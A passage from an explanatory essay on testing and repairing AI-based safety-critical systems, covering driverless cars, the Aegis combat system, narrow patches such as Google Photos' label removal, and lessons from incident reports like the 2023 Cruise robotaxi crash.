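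A person or program still has to propose each scene. Random sampling can vary wind speed only if the simulator already includes wind. If the designers of the Thule radar had built a simulator in 1960, they would probably have left out the moon. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes one method that tests combinations of scenario factors but depends on expert knowledge. A language model can draw on far more material than a small team of engineers, and it might well generate a scene in which a bag has a brick inside. But it is less likely to generate a scene that nobody has written about, and the simulator has to represent the relevant physics.

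Finding 500 layouts that cause collisions also doesn't show how often a car will meet one on the road.

### The costs of safer designs

The most direct precaution is to restrict where a system operates. A company could avoid most flying bags by keeping its cars off freeways in high winds. This reduces service, however, and a simple restriction can exclude many conditions that the system could handle. In *When and How Severely*, a single limit on sensor noise was stricter than necessary in four of six driving scenarios. Setting a separate limit for each scenario would allow some of the excluded use but require more testing.

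The car must also detect when it is about to leave its permitted conditions. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless car needs a safe response when conditions suddenly change. Stopping isn't always safe. In one case they describe, a concert overloaded a mobile network and stranded robotaxis on a different street.

Independent sensors can help when one kind of sensor misreads a scene. ISO's 2019 edition describes a picture of a child painted on a road to make drivers slow down. A camera may mistake it for a real child, but radar should detect no upright object there. Software can also check how the picture shifts as the car approaches, since a flat image moves differently from a standing child. A second satellite viewpoint can help with missile warning for the same reason.

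MITRE cites commercial aircraft with three independent flight computers, each containing three processors from different manufacturers. This protects against faults in one design, but it costs more and requires a rule for resolving disagreements. It also doesn't help if all the designers work from the same mistaken specification. For example, three computers programmed to drive over anything that looks like plastic film would all drive over a bag with a brick in it.

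Simpler systems are easier to check. Haug and colleagues recommend loosely connected parts and narrow tasks, and use the Israeli Harpy missile as an example. The missile circles over an area, homes in on any radar that illuminates it and returns if its fuel runs low. They say it has few if any unforeseen contingencies. That seems too optimistic, because the rule as they describe it does not depend on who owns the radar or who is standing beside it.

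MITRE also advises making a mission less dependent on AI where possible, and limiting how extreme the AI's outputs can be. In ISO's example, emergency braking can reduce a car's speed by at most 50 km/h. This limit makes needless braking less dangerous, but it also means that a car approaching a stationary truck at 80 km/h could still hit it at 30 km/h.

Engineers can also run a new system in its real surroundings without letting it act. The US Navy has done this with Aegis, a shipboard system that detects and shoots down aircraft and missiles. NAVSEA's *Virtualized Combat System Completes Critical Navy First* (2024) reports that an early test version, which ran on virtual computers, went to sea aboard USS Monterey with no connection to the ship's weapons. About three years later, a full version aboard USS Winston S. Churchill shot down an air target.

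Such a trial exposes the software to real weather, sea clutter and passing aircraft without letting a mistaken decision to fire harm anyone. But attacks are rare in peacetime, so the trial measures false alarms much better than misses. It also can't show what would happen after the system acted. For example, recordings of when a car would have braked can show that it mistakes bags for rocks, but not whether the driver behind would have stopped in time.

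Simulated missiles can test more of the process. In February 2024, the destroyer Churchill became the first US Navy ship to use missile simulators during an at-sea qualification trial (Naval Surface Warfare Center, Port Hueneme Division, 2024). Live trials are still necessary but can be expensive. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported that a target drone struck the cruiser USS Chancellorsville during an Aegis test. Repairs delayed the next stage of cruiser testing by about six months.

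Long tests also create pressure to use a system before testing is finished. DOT&E reported that the Navy expected to finish testing one generation of Aegis software in fiscal year 2024 but planned to put a version into service before then. A later DOT&E report gave fiscal year 2027 as the expected completion date.

### Narrow patches and deeper repairs

After an incident, engineers can block the particular mistake or change the assumption that led to it. For example, a human contestant on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* answered "What are the 20's?" and the host ruled it wrong. IBM's question-answering computer Watson then gave the same answer, because its programmers had not designed it to learn from a rival's mistake.

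A narrow fix would stop Watson from repeating a rejected answer word for word, but Watson might still answer "the 1920s". A broader fix would give Watson the other contestants' answers and the host's rulings as evidence. This would also cover rephrased answers, but it would take more work and could introduce new mistakes, for example if Watson misinterpreted an answer.

In 2015, Google Photos labelled pictures of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and made a narrow fix, removing the label. When Wired tested the software in 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys found nothing, even though the test collection included pictures of these animals.

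The patch reliably prevented a deeply offensive mistake, which retraining might only have made less common. But it also made the software worse at finding animals, and removing a label doesn't improve how a classifier recognises people. A deeper repair would involve checking whether the training and test pictures represented people of all skin colours well enough, then measuring the error rate for each group.

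A carmaker can make repairs as narrow as removing a label from the list, even though it can't remove "pedestrian". If a car brakes for a white bag, engineers might add pictures of white bags to its training data. To find out whether the repair works for other lightweight objects, they should test the car with clear bags, paper sacks and sheets of foam that they did not use in training. If it still brakes for those, it has probably learned to recognise white bags but not which objects are lightweight.

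The best response is often to make a narrow patch immediately and a deeper repair later. But if the patch stops the incidents, the company may never make the deeper repair. Waymo's repeated recalls for closed freeway lanes show that a remedy for one description of a problem can leave similar cases unsolved.

### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports can reveal situations that nobody raised during design. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her. It then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most crashes, but the designers had not ensured that the car would first locate the injured person.

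The case also shows how much reports depend on what companies disclose. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, which made the event look like an unavoidable collision that another driver had caused. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

Crash reports also miss failures that cause no collision. San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, according to Koopman and Widen. None definitely harmed anyone, but they took up firefighters' attention and could have delayed help. Eleven of the 74 happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. That doesn't prove the cars performed worse there, because emergency calls there are also among the most frequent in the country. To compare districts, investigators would need to know how many emergency scenes the cars handled without trouble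 in each.

Companies can learn more from their own driving records. ISO 21448 suggests recording events such as emergency manoeuvres and unexpected takeovers by a driver. But these records can miss cases where a car misclassifies an object with high confidence, because the car may do nothing unusual. If it labels a bag with a brick inside as light debris and the bag passes between its wheels, there is no hard braking or jolt to record.

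A company also has to review randomly chosen stretches of ordinary driving to find such mistakes. If the software silently misreads one scene in 10,000, reviewers need to check about 30,000 random scenes for a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistake. Reviewing them at a minute each would take 500 hours, and the reviewers would still have to recognise the mistake.
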